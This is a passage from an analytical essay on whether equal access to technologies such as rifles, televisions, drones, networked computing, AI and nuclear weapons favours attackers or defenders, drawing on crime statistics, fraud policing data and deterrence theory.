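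Cronin's other main case is the AK-47 rifle. The Soviet Union kept it secret at first, but by the 1960s factories in several countries were making it, and rebels often carried the same rifle as the soldiers they fought. Rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars from 1900 to 1949 and 55 percent after 1950. Cronin warns that the rifle was only one cause. Many of the later wars were against colonial powers that were losing the will to stay, and outside governments supplied many rebels with money and training as well as guns. The rifle probably helped by making the two sides more evenly matched in close fighting, where the rebels could usually choose the time and place.

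### Televisions and empty houses

Between 1960 and 1975, the rate of reported burglary in the United States tripled. For much of that time, unemployment and urban poverty were falling, which should have reduced crime if poverty was its main cause. *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (Cohen and Felson, 1979) proposed that prosperity had made crime easier.

According to the routine activity approach, a theft or assault can happen only when a willing offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, with no one there who could prevent it. Crime can therefore rise sharply even if the number of willing offenders stays the same. In the simplest case, if twice as many houses contain something worth stealing and each is empty twice as often, a burglar has four times as many opportunities.

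Both changes were under way. The lightest television in the Sears catalog weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. As more women went to work or college and more people lived alone, the share of homes that were empty at eight in the morning rose by almost half between 1960 and 1971.

To test the theory, Cohen and Felson calculated a household activity ratio for each year from 1947 to 1974:

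(married women with jobs and a husband at home + households without a married couple) / all households

Here "a husband at home" means only that the couple lived together. In a town of 100 households, with 20 such women and 30 households without a married couple, the ratio would be 0.5. When the ratio is higher, people probably spend more time away from home and family. Cohen and Felson found that rates of burglary, robbery, aggravated assault, rape and homicide all rose significantly with the ratio, after allowing for unemployment and the share of the population aged 15 to 24.

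This result is weaker than it sounds. The test has only 28 annual observations, and the ratio climbed steadily after the war, so many other things that rose in those years would also have appeared to predict crime. What burglars took, and when, is more convincing. Daytime burglaries of homes grew from about a sixth of all burglaries in 1960 to a third in 1975. For every $100 that Americans spent on electronic appliances in 1975, thieves stole $6.82 worth, compared with 12 cents for furniture and other household durables. A general decline in morals wouldn't explain why thieves increasingly favored electronics over furniture and struck during the day.

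Householders and burglars had access to the same consumer goods, but goods such as televisions neither protected houses nor made burglars better at breaking in. In the formula *H* = *N* × *p* × *h*, the number of worthwhile attempts (*N*) rose, and so did the value of what a thief could carry away (*h*), even if the chance of success at any given door (*p*) did not.

Light goods and empty homes kept burglary high for a time, but it has fallen steeply since 2006, even though phones and laptops weigh far less than the televisions of 1970. Used electronics lost much of their resale value, and owners can lock a stolen phone remotely. Buildings also became harder to break into. The Netherlands began requiring burglar-resistant doors and windows in new homes in 1999, and Vollaard and van Ours found that this reduced burglary in those homes by about a quarter.

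### Cheap drones

A drone lets someone with little money attack from the air, which used to require an air force. Hammes recounts that between 2015 and 2017, separatists in Ukraine used small drones to drop grenades on four ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. The Iraqis fired rifles at the drones, with little effect.

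Criminals soon began using drones as weapons too. Mexico's defense ministry counted 5 attacks with explosive-carrying drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. In August 2025, according to Colombian authorities, an armed group used a drone to bring down a police helicopter, killing at least twelve officers.

Large armies are vulnerable as well. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases far from the front. American officials estimated that the drones hit as many as twenty aircraft and destroyed about ten. Russia was building huge numbers of its own drones, but drones, like dynamite in the 1890s, were of little use for guarding a parked bomber against a surprise attack.

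Stopping a drone can cost much more than launching one. Russia's long-range attack drones cost very roughly $35,000 each in 2025:

| Weapon used to stop the drone | Approximate cost per shot | Compared with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | over 110 times as much |
| Navy SM-2 missile | $2 million | almost 60 times as much |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | about a twelfth |

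Firing a $4 million missile may still be worth it if it saves a power station that would cost $50 million to replace. The supply of missiles limits defenders more than the price does. The United States made about 600 of the latest Patriot interceptors in 2025, while Russia launched more than 800 drones at Ukraine in a single night that September.

Ukraine's interceptor drones can cost less than the drones they destroy. Even if it takes five interceptors to stop one $35,000 attacking drone, the defender spends $15,000. The equal-access argument works well here because the same cheap motors, cameras and batteries help both sides. But interceptors also need radar and trained crews, so they protect a country at war better than a village in Michoacán. Jamming a drone's radio link is another cheap defense, but by 2025 both armies in Ukraine were flying drones that had no radio link to jam because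 they were guided through a long optical fiber.

Civilian defenses have developed more slowly. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport, near London, for much of two days and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. The police never found an operator, and some people doubt that there was a drone. A hobby drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, but only a few US federal agencies could legally disable a drone in flight until December 2025, when Congress extended the power to trained state and local police.

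### Testing what the cases have in common

All these attackers had plenty of poorly guarded targets. London in the 1890s had as many crowded cafés and theaters as Paris, and a large community of exiled anarchists, but Britain largely avoided anarchist terrorism. Jensen partly credits Britain's popular political leaders and its unions, which had four times as many members as France's.

This seems to conflict with Cohen and Felson, who explained a crime wave without assuming any new criminals. The difference may be how many people were already willing to commit the crime. If a city has 10,000 potential burglars, many of whom lack good opportunities, more empty houses will mean more burglaries. But five potential bombers already have more cafés than they could ever attack, so opening another hundred would not lead to more bombings. For rare and extreme crimes, the number of willing people and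 their access to a weapon should therefore matter more than the number of targets.

Drones fit this pattern. Americans had registered about 800,000 of them by 2025, and there were plenty of targets, such as stadiums and outdoor concerts, but nobody had carried out a deadly terrorist attack with a drone in the United States. This is some evidence that few people are willing to attack this way, but it doesn't show how many would be if an attack took less skill and effort than it has so far.

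Another shared feature is anonymity, which protected the men who bombed the Italian parliament and whoever may have flown a drone at Gatwick. But burglars usually stayed anonymous too, and burglary still fell. Attackers can also do well without much anonymity. Before the First World War, Russia was one of the few countries that required passports, and its secret police had the largest foreign network, yet it had by far the most political murders.

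Being cheaper than the defense doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed either. Rockets fired from Gaza have often cost a few hundred dollars each, while an interceptor for Israel's Iron Dome costs about $50,000. Yet in the fighting of May 2021, Israel's military reported stopping about 90 percent of the rockets heading for populated areas. Israel could afford the interceptors, the attackers had a limited number of rockets, and Iron Dome ignored rockets that would land in open fields. A poor town facing a gang's drones has none of these advantages.

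Weak policing comes closest to explaining the worst outcomes, including Russia after 1905 and the parts of Mexico and Colombia where armed groups rival the state. But many anarchists also went to Egypt and Tangier, where several governments shared or disputed authority over the police, and Jensen's list of continents with anarchist bombings and assassinations doesn't include Africa. He describes both places as havens, and anarchists who hid there had a reason not to draw attention to them.

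In these cases, equal access to the technology also did little to help defenders, because police could not use dynamite to find a bomber and a household could not use a television to guard its home. Defenders do much better when they can use the same technology to stop the attack, as they can with interceptor drones. But Britain managed without that advantage in the 1890s. The Special Branch had no more use for dynamite than the police in Rome or Barcelona did, and its detectives foiled bombings with informers and surveillance, which they could have used in any earlier decade.

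## Why is so little online crime punished?

Networked computing is the closest precedent for AI, because criminals, victims and the police all got it, and people use it for nearly everything. In England and Wales, which keep unusually detailed figures, fraud and computer misuse now make up more than half of the crimes in the main official survey, but very few of those offences lead to a charge.

### Crimes, reports and charges

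The ONS, Britain's statistics office, interviews people at home about crimes they suffered in the past year, including those they never reported. For the year to June 2026, it estimated 4.5 million frauds and 817,000 cases of computer misuse, such as breaking into someone's email. Together these made up about 55 percent of the 9.7 million crimes in the survey's headline total, which leaves out sexual offenses, stalking and all crimes against businesses.

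Far fewer frauds reach the police. Victims sent 348,944 reports to the national fraud reporting service in the same year, about one for every thirteen frauds in the survey. Two industry bodies passed on about 1.4 million more from banks and other companies, but these include frauds in which the company itself was the victim. Reports from one of the bodies, UK Finance, rose by 79 percent in a year, mainly because it worked more closely with its members. Fraud rose by only 11 percent in the survey, which is the better guide to trends because changes in reporting don't affect it.

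Police records are still the only way to follow what happens to a case. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, publishes the outcomes every year, but the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud because the police were switching to a new reporting system. The latest figures are therefore in the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*:

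| Year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offenses | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offenses sent to a police force to investigate | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offenses that led to a charge | 5,530 | 61 |
| Charges per 1,000 recorded offenses | 4.5 | 1.1 |

For other crimes with a victim, such as theft and assault, the police brought 63 charges per 1,000 offenses. The ONS survey estimated 4.2 million frauds that year, or about 760 for every charge. The ratio is rough because some charges were for frauds committed in earlier years or against businesses.

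Most frauds never reach a detective. Of the 42,847 fraud cases that the police closed that year, about 13 percent ended in a charge, twice the rate for other crimes with a victim. Detectives received only the cases with a promising lead, so this doesn't mean they are better at solving fraud than theft. Choosing cases well seems to help, since the number of charges rose by 49 percent in a year after the police changed how they select frauds for investigation.

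The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Fake investments accounted for $8.6 billion of this, according to a brochure from IC3, the FBI's complaint center. Reported losses rose 26 percent from 2024, though an unknown number of victims never report, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. The average complaint involved about $20,700, probably far more than a typical victim loses, because few people report small losses to the FBI.

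### Too few investigators

*A 'victimless crime'?* (Skidmore, 2025), a study for the Police Foundation, a British think tank, counted only 866 economic crime officers in England and Wales in March 2021, or 0.64 percent of the police workforce. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a newer and broader count by a law firm, which found 3,258.5 full-time staff in economic and cyber crime roles. That is about 1.4 percent of the whole workforce, which the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* puts at about 234,000.

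Their number grew by 31 percent in five years, while recorded fraud and computer misuse grew by 88 percent. There are now 448 recorded offenses a year per employee, up from 311. Some of the increase in recorded offenses may come from better reporting by companies. But if each employee still brought as many cases to a charge as before, the share of recorded offenses that led to a charge would have fallen by about 30 percent.

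A larger increase in crime would have a much greater effect. Suppose 1,000 investigators can each secure ten convictions a year, and each fraud earns the criminal £250. In Becker's model, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of punishment:

| Frauds a year | Convictions | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | £2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | £25,000 |
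| 4,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.25% | £100,000 |

With 4 million frauds, bringing the chance of punishment back to 10 percent would take 40,000 investigators, more than a quarter of all police officers in England and Wales.

The table makes frequent fraudsters look safer than they would be if everyone faced the same risk per fraud. Someone who commits 400 frauds a year, with a 0.25 percent chance of punishment for each, has a 63 percent chance of at least one conviction, which would frighten many people. In practice, nearly all of the risk falls on fraudsters the British police can reach.

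### Why the police can't reach most fraudsters

More than two-thirds of fraud cases have an international element, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). British police can't arrest someone in another country, so they depend on the police there. This can work, as it did in July 2025, when Indian police raided a call center whose more than 100 British victims had lost over £390,000. But that case also required help from Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and Microsoft.

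Police boundaries hinder fraud investigations even within Britain. In 78 percent of the frauds that Skidmore and colleagues examined from 2016–17, the victim and the offender lived in different police areas. These cases usually go to the suspect's local force, which has little reason to prioritise them over local rapes and assaults when none of the victims live in its area. The City of London Police has been the national lead force for fraud for 20 years (Police Professional, *Response to fraud must transform faster, warns City of London Police*, 2026), but it has had no power to order other forces to take a case.

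American police had a similar problem with bank robbers who drove across state lines, and Congress didn't fix it until 1934. Britain now plans to give responsibility for fraud to a new National Police Service. The Home Office's *From local to national* (2026) admits that policing "has not kept pace" with a changing world.

Identifying a fraudster takes skilled work because he can hide his location, fake a British phone number and use an account in someone else's name. Investigators may need records from a phone company, a social network and several banks, and must then prove who was using the accounts. According to the Home Office, a fraud case takes more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average case. In a 2018 survey, 22 of 32 police forces left all or most fraud to general detectives. One senior officer told Skidmore that people exaggerate the difficulty, and called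 fraud "pimped up theft". That description fits some local cases, such as a carer who empties a patient's bank account, but not a gang working from three countries.

Many losses are also too small to investigate one at a time. A gang that takes £200 from each of 10,000 people steals £2 million, but no single loss justifies months of a detective's work, and many forces turn away cases below a certain value. The national reporting service tries to solve this by bundling reports that seem to involve the same suspects, sometimes hundreds at once. To do this well, it needs information from different companies. A social network may have the messages used to deceive a victim, while a bank has the payment record. A police leader told Skidmore that banks are willing to share data with the police but reluctant to share it with each other.

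A gang is harder to spot when most of its victims don't report the crime. Some have already got their money back from the bank, and others are ashamed. In a survey of fraud victims by the Police Foundation and the University of Portsmouth, 40 percent felt guilt and shame. Some victims also expect nothing to come of a report, and they are usually right, since the police consider only 3.5 percent of reported frauds suitable for investigation.

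More money would not solve all of this. *Beyond resources*, a study based on interviews with 24 experienced officers, found that police often see fraud as less harmful than violent crime and unappealing to investigate. According to the Law Gazette, Jonathan Fisher, a barrister who reviewed fraud law for the government, also concluded that fraud "has historically been treated with indifference".

Finally, the money is hard to follow. Fraudsters ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency, or move the money through mules, people who lend out their bank accounts for a fee or under pressure. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer, so investigators can often follow the coins, but the record contains no names. A determined effort can succeed, but no police force could put that much work into recovering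 £250. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged the head of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate they accused of running scam centers with forced labor, and moved to seize about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion.

### Protection by banks, phone companies and software makers

Despite all this, most people bank and shop online without much fear, mainly because companies block most attacks before they succeed. This is a private form of deterrence by denial. An academic told Skidmore that Lloyds Bank alone has 8,000 staff working on economic crime. That is about two and a half times the number in the economic and cyber crime teams of all police forces in England and Wales combined.

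UK Finance, which represents the banks, reported that its members stopped £870 million of unauthorized fraud in the first half of 2025. In unauthorized fraud, a criminal takes money without the customer's agreement, for instance with a stolen card number. The Home Office reports that £371.8 million got through, so by these figures the banks stopped about 70 percent. The true share may be lower, because a criminal who tries the same stolen card five times could appear in the total as five frauds prevented. Phone companies have blocked more than a billion fraudulent texts since 2022.

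Computer misuse figures are better evidence because they don't come from the companies doing the blocking. The ONS survey found 54 percent fewer cases in the year to June 2026 than in the year to March 2017, although cases rose by 23 percent in the last year. Police can hardly have caused the long decline with 61 charges a year. Automatic updates, better spam filters and login codes sent to phones are more likely explanations, but the survey can't separate their effects. Fraud rose by 34 percent over the same period, so some criminals may have switched from breaking into computers to deceiving their owners.

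Blocking an attack leaves the attacker free to try again, often at almost no cost. When banks added login codes, for example, criminals started persuading customers to read the codes out over the phone. Companies therefore have to keep up their defenses indefinitely, while a prison sentence stops a fraudster for years. Companies can also block honest people by mistake, and a customer whose bank freezes her account has fewer protections than a suspect in court.

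How hard a company works to prevent fraud depends partly on who pays for the losses. Banks used to leave many victims with the loss if someone had tricked them into making the payment themselves. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most such victims, and in the first year they returned £173 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in cases covered by the rule. The rule gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, but it doesn't make a social network pay when the fraud started with a fake advertisement on its site.

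*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by the security researcher Ross Anderson and colleagues, found that about half of all property crime had moved online, by both number of crimes and value. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since the group's first study in 2012. But electronic payments had grown even faster, so fraud had fallen slightly as a share of all payments and the system had become a little safer for bank card users.

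They also thought society spent too much on protection such as antivirus software and too little on catching criminals, especially those who run services that other criminals use. Catching one of these people protects the customers of every bank, so no single bank has much reason to pay for it. LoJack, the hidden car tracker, had the same problem because it also protected the cars of people who hadn't bought it.

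The Home Office more recently estimated that fraud alone cost England and Wales at least £14.4 billion in 2023–24, or about £230 per resident. The government's previous strategy put the cost at £6.8 billion, but the new estimate also covers fraud against businesses, so the cost has probably not doubled. Both figures include costs besides stolen money, such as the harm to victims' health.

### How long do takedowns last?

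Police have had some success against the criminal services that worried Anderson and colleagues. In April 2023, they closed Genesis Market, a website that offered more than 80 million stolen passwords and other login details from over two million victims. Closing such a site can protect far more people than arresting one of its customers, but only if the customers can't easily switch to another site.

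The best measurements of how long the effects of police action last come from studies of booters, websites that charge a small fee to knock another site offline by flooding it with traffic. Researchers can count these attacks whether or not anyone reports them. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier and colleagues, found that an FBI operation in December 2018 reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

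Vu and colleagues studied a larger international operation in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). The first wave of seizures, in December 2022, cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, although the new versions attracted far fewer visitors. A second wave in 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks.

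The effects of a takedown may last longer when it destroys trust among criminals. In February 2024, police from several countries took over the website of LockBit, then the leading ransomware gang, and used it to publish information about the gang's partners. LockBit had a new site within a week but never fully recovered. Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. More victims were also refusing to pay, so police action wasn't the only cause of the drop.

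The FBI has also tried to interrupt frauds in progress by finding victims of fake cryptocurrency investments and warning them before they send more money. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has warned more than 8,000 people since 2024 and reduced losses by over $500 million. That is about $62,000 per person, and it depends on a guess about how much more each victim would have lost. But even a tenth of that amount would justify a phone call, and agents can warn victims without first finding the fraudster.

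### AI in fraud

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI. It counts 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday. That is about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of losses. The real figures are probably higher, because a victim can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote a convincing email. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, almost twice the overall average. That may be because people are more likely to notice or mention AI in the kinds of fraud that cost the most, such as fake investments, rather than because AI lets fraudsters steal more.

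Controlled experiments can measure the effect of AI more directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers emails designed to get them to click a link. Some received a generic email, some received one that human experts had tailored to them, and some received one from an AI system that had researched them online and written the email without human help. Of those who received the generic email, 12 percent clicked the link, compared with 54 percent for both the human experts' emails and the AI system's.

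In this test, AI brought the mass mailer up to the expert's level but helped the expert little. Adding human help to the AI raised the share of people who clicked to only 56 percent. This leveling matters because personal research used to limit how many people a skilled fraudster could target. But clicking a link is only the first step in a fraud. The experiment included no bank that could stop a payment, and a spam filter might have caught some of the emails.

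AI can also imitate people the victim trusts. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. Such cases show that the method can work, but not that it is common.

The most alarming numbers tend to come from companies that sell protection or advice. In *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes and other fraud in banking*, the consulting firm Deloitte (2024) forecast that AI could help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, most of which AI can't have caused, so the $40 billion isn't the cost of AI fraud, though people sometimes quote it that way.

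British statistics don't yet show how much AI is adding to fraud. The ONS attributes the latest rise to bank and credit account fraud, which often involves stolen card details. The Home Office says the causes of unauthorized fraud are unclear, and that it is only "likely" that criminals are tailoring AI tools to particular victims.

### AI in policing

Banks and phone companies were using AI to block suspicious payments and texts well before the police had much of it. Some companies run chatbots that pose as gullible victims to waste fraudsters' time. The Home Office planned a 2026 trial of a tool that checks websites for signs of fraud, so that investigators can ask for their removal sooner. It is also paying for software to help recover stolen money. The government expects AI to free up millions of police hours, but those hours will reduce fraud only if police chiefs devote them to it.

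Software that links crimes, such as the KeyCrime program that Milan's police used against robbers, should work well on fraud, because fraudsters repeat themselves even more than robbers do. The same phone number, bank account or script can turn up in thousands of reports. A program could find these connections in minutes, and another could sort through the messages and bank records that make fraud cases so slow. If these programs let each investigator handle ten times as many cases, and the number of frauds stayed the same, the chance of punishment in the last row of the table would rise from 0.25 to 2.5 percent. But a shared bank account often leads only to a money mule in Britain. To arrest the people who recruited the mule, the police may still have to wait months for a foreign government to respond to a request for help.

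## Does peace between states survive when all gain the same weapons?

British police can ask a foreign government to arrest a fraudster there, but no police force can arrest the leaders of a great power. A state that fears another relies mainly on its own weapons and on allies, and its rivals can often get the same weapons.

A state that arms to protect itself usually alarms its neighbors, because it could use the same weapons against them. Two states can therefore come to fear each other even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis calls this the security dilemma, and his *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account of it. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off German trade.

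### When attack is easier than defense

One of Jervis's two questions about the offense-defense balance is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer largely determines whether the two states end up in an arms race. Suppose 50 cents is enough. If the rival adds $100 million of weapons, the state responds with $50 million, the rival responds to that with $25 million, and so on. The race dies out after the rival has added about $133 million and the state about $67 million. But if offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the additions grow from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money or starts a war.

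The other question is whether a state does better by striking first or by waiting, given the forces it already has. This matters most in a crisis. If striking first wins wars, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack once it thinks war is coming, and it knows its rival has the same reason.

Changes in relative strength are also more frightening when conquest is easy. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, imagines two states whose forces go from a ratio of 2 to 1 to a ratio of 1 to 2. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If it needs only one and a half times, the first state can conquer the second before the change, and the second can conquer the first afterward.

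Having similar forces did not keep France and Germany at peace in 1914. Waltz writes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that both believed they were quite evenly matched, and both still hoped to win. Most leaders expected a short war that would favor whoever moved first, so the armies rushed to mobilize. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The same countries' navies did begin the war by preparing to defend themselves, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port.

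Van Evera concludes from case studies of Europe, ancient China and the United States that leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense affect the risk of war even more than the real balance does. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that easy conquest should make states more careful, because they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera finds the logic sound but knows of very few leaders who reasoned that way.

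The security dilemma also depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A line of forts can't invade anyone, but a tank can stop an invasion or lead one. Jervis combines this with the offense-defense balance to describe four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Very dangerous, as Europe seemed in 1914 | Some mutual fear, but states can often be secure together, as in most of history |
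| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but its preparation gives a warning | Very safe |

AI probably belongs in the top row, since the same model could help run an air defense system or plan an invasion. A rival that sees a country buying more computing power learns little about what the country intends.

### Why nuclear deterrence can work between equals

Jervis argues that nuclear weapons can work like a strong defense, even though they seem to belong in the worst of the four worlds because no country can reliably defend its cities against a large nuclear attack. They work this way if each side has a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return. Two rivals can both have this capability at once, and then neither gains by shooting first in a crisis. It was also fairly cheap, since in 1978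 the United States spent less than 1 percent of its output on deterring a direct attack.

Giving both sides the same weapons doesn't guarantee a second-strike capability. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all 100 destroys at most 50 of its rival's missiles, leaving itself with none and its rival with at least 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, a state can destroy all 100 of its rival's silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. The two sides are equal in both cases, but the extra warheads give each a strong reason to strike first.

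Submarines reduce this danger because their missiles are of little use for finding other submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Anti-submarine weapons and missile defenses are more alarming, though they sound more defensive. A state that could find all of its rival's submarines, or protect its own cities from their missiles, could attack without fearing retaliation. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses in a 1972 treaty. Better defenses for everyone can make nuclear deterrence less stable, although the equal-access argument treats them as a clear gain.

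### Would more nuclear states mean fewer wars?

If nuclear weapons kept the peace between the superpowers, they might do the same for everyone. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker took this reasoning furthest, arguing that the chance of a conflict between two states becoming nuclear falls to zero when all nations have nuclear weapons. Waltz, who was more cautious, thought a gradual spread would be better than none, but also better than a rapid one, which would give states too little time to learn to live with the bomb.

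Waltz's main argument is that nuclear weapons make it much easier to see that a war isn't worth fighting. A government that starts a conventional war can hope to win, and it expects to survive even if it loses. Before attacking a nuclear state, it must ask whether it would lose one city, two or ten. Waltz thought this would frighten even reckless rulers, since they want to have a country left to rule. He noted that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya became cautious when foreign retaliation might have threatened their hold on power.

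Waltz also thought that a small arsenal would be enough to deter an attack, because warheads are easy to hide and move. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it wouldn't guarantee all of them. If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten hidden warheads, it would have only a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten.

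The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed with Waltz in a book-length debate, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003). He argued that a country's armed forces may not act cautiously even when caution is clearly in the country's interest, because they are large organizations with their own habits and interests. Deterrence is stable only if no country attacks a rival that is still building its first bombs, enough weapons can survive a first strike, and no weapon goes off by accident or without orders. Sagan found problems with all three conditions, even in the United States, where civilians have firm control of the military.

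In 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, warned the other military chiefs against leaving America's survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". He wanted the country ready to risk war before the Soviet Union could destroy it. President Eisenhower rejected a preventive war, partly because he saw no use in conquering a continent of starvation and disease. American commanders later favored attacking China's nuclear sites, and the Soviet military prepared to do so in 1969, but civilian leaders also refused those attacks. Sagan fears that civilians would have less say in countries where generals run the government. Pakistan's military-led government attacked India in 1965, hoping to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces.

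Weapons that look safe from attack can also be vulnerable because of their operators' routines. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, but it parked most of them wing tip to wing tip. Its dawn patrols always ended at 7:30, and the Israelis attacked at 7:45, while the crews were eating breakfast. In the 1970s the US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific because it had tapped an underwater cable that carried their orders. The Navy found the cable easily because a sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there.

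Sagan's most worrying evidence is about accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine test missiles in California and then launched a tenth on a scheduled test, apparently without considering how this might look to the Soviets. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without higher approval. On October 28, American commanders received a warning that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. When nothing exploded, they discovered that a radar operator had loaded a tape simulating an attack.

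Even precautions could be dangerous. The United States kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar base in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed on the sea ice near the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. None caused a nuclear explosion, but if one had, commanders would have seen the same evidence they expected from a Soviet attack.

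Waltz could answer that none of these incidents led to a nuclear war, and that every nuclear state has so far kept control of its weapons. But deterrence affects only people's decisions, so no threat of retaliation could have stopped the operator from loading the wrong tape. Sagan has the better case on accidents, though the long peace between the superpowers is a strong point for Waltz's side.

Waltz's claim that nuclear states don't want to fight at all has held up less well. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999 and attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025. Both conflicts stayed limited, so nuclear weapons may be better at keeping wars small than at preventing them.

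### More pairs and missing addresses

Even very reliable deterrence is likely to fail somewhere if enough rivals depend on it for long enough. A group of *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so today's nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and 20 would form 190. Most of these pairs pose little danger. Britain and France, for instance, don't need nuclear weapons to deter each other.

Suppose only five pairs of nuclear-armed states are hostile, and each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fighting a nuclear war in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is about 22 percent. With 20 hostile pairs it is 63 percent, even though the risk for each pair is unchanged. The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

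The calculation leaves out the conventional wars that more nuclear weapons might prevent, which are a large part of Waltz's case. It also leaves out how one rivalry can affect another. If India builds more missiles because of China, Pakistan may respond. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that a world of many regional nuclear rivalries could be harder to manage than the Cold War was.

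Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. Waltz argued that a state that set off a bomb anonymously could never be sure of staying hidden. That is a good answer for a government. If an attack would gain it something worth 1, and its country is worth 1,000, even a 1 percent chance of losing the country outweighs the gain. But a group with no territory has much less to lose, and there remains the minority whom no penalty deters.

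Waltz argued that anyone who believes terrorists could hide a bomb should believe that states can hide theirs. This supports his view that small arsenals can survive an attack, but it also means that a stolen bomb would be hard to find. The main reason terrorists have not had nuclear weapons is that governments guard the bombs and the materials for making them. Many states have also chosen not to build any. Waltz cited an estimate that more than forty countries could make nuclear weapons in 1981, and only nine have them now. The nuclear peace is therefore evidence about a few governments with territory to lose, during a period when governments have tried hard to keep these weapons from everyone else.

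### Why a moderate advantage for attackers may be the worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a large advantage for attackers can do less harm to states than a moderate one. Most scholars have assumed instead that states are worse off the easier attack becomes.

In their model, two identical states each have resources of 1 a year and spend a share of them, *a*, on weapons. Weapons improve a state's chance of winning a war but are otherwise useless. The loser of a war gets nothing from then on, while the winner takes the loser's territory and can stop buying weapons because it has no rival left. In the simplest version, the amount spent on weapons is fixed, and a state gains by attacking a peaceful rival if

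1 − *a* + *pF* / (1 − *d*) > (1 − *a* + *v*/2) / (1 − *d*)

The left side is the value of war and the right side is the value of peace. *p* is the attacker's chance of winning, and *F* is the yearly benefit of victory minus the cost of the war. *v* is the value of whatever the two states dispute, which they split in peacetime. *d* is how much next year's income counts compared with this year's.

For example, let *v* be 0.5, *d* be 0.9 and *F* be 1.55. If both states spend 10 percent of their resources on weapons, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 68 percent. If they spend 50 percent, the threshold falls to 45 percent. When keeping the peace takes up enough of a state's resources, the state may therefore start a war that it will probably lose.

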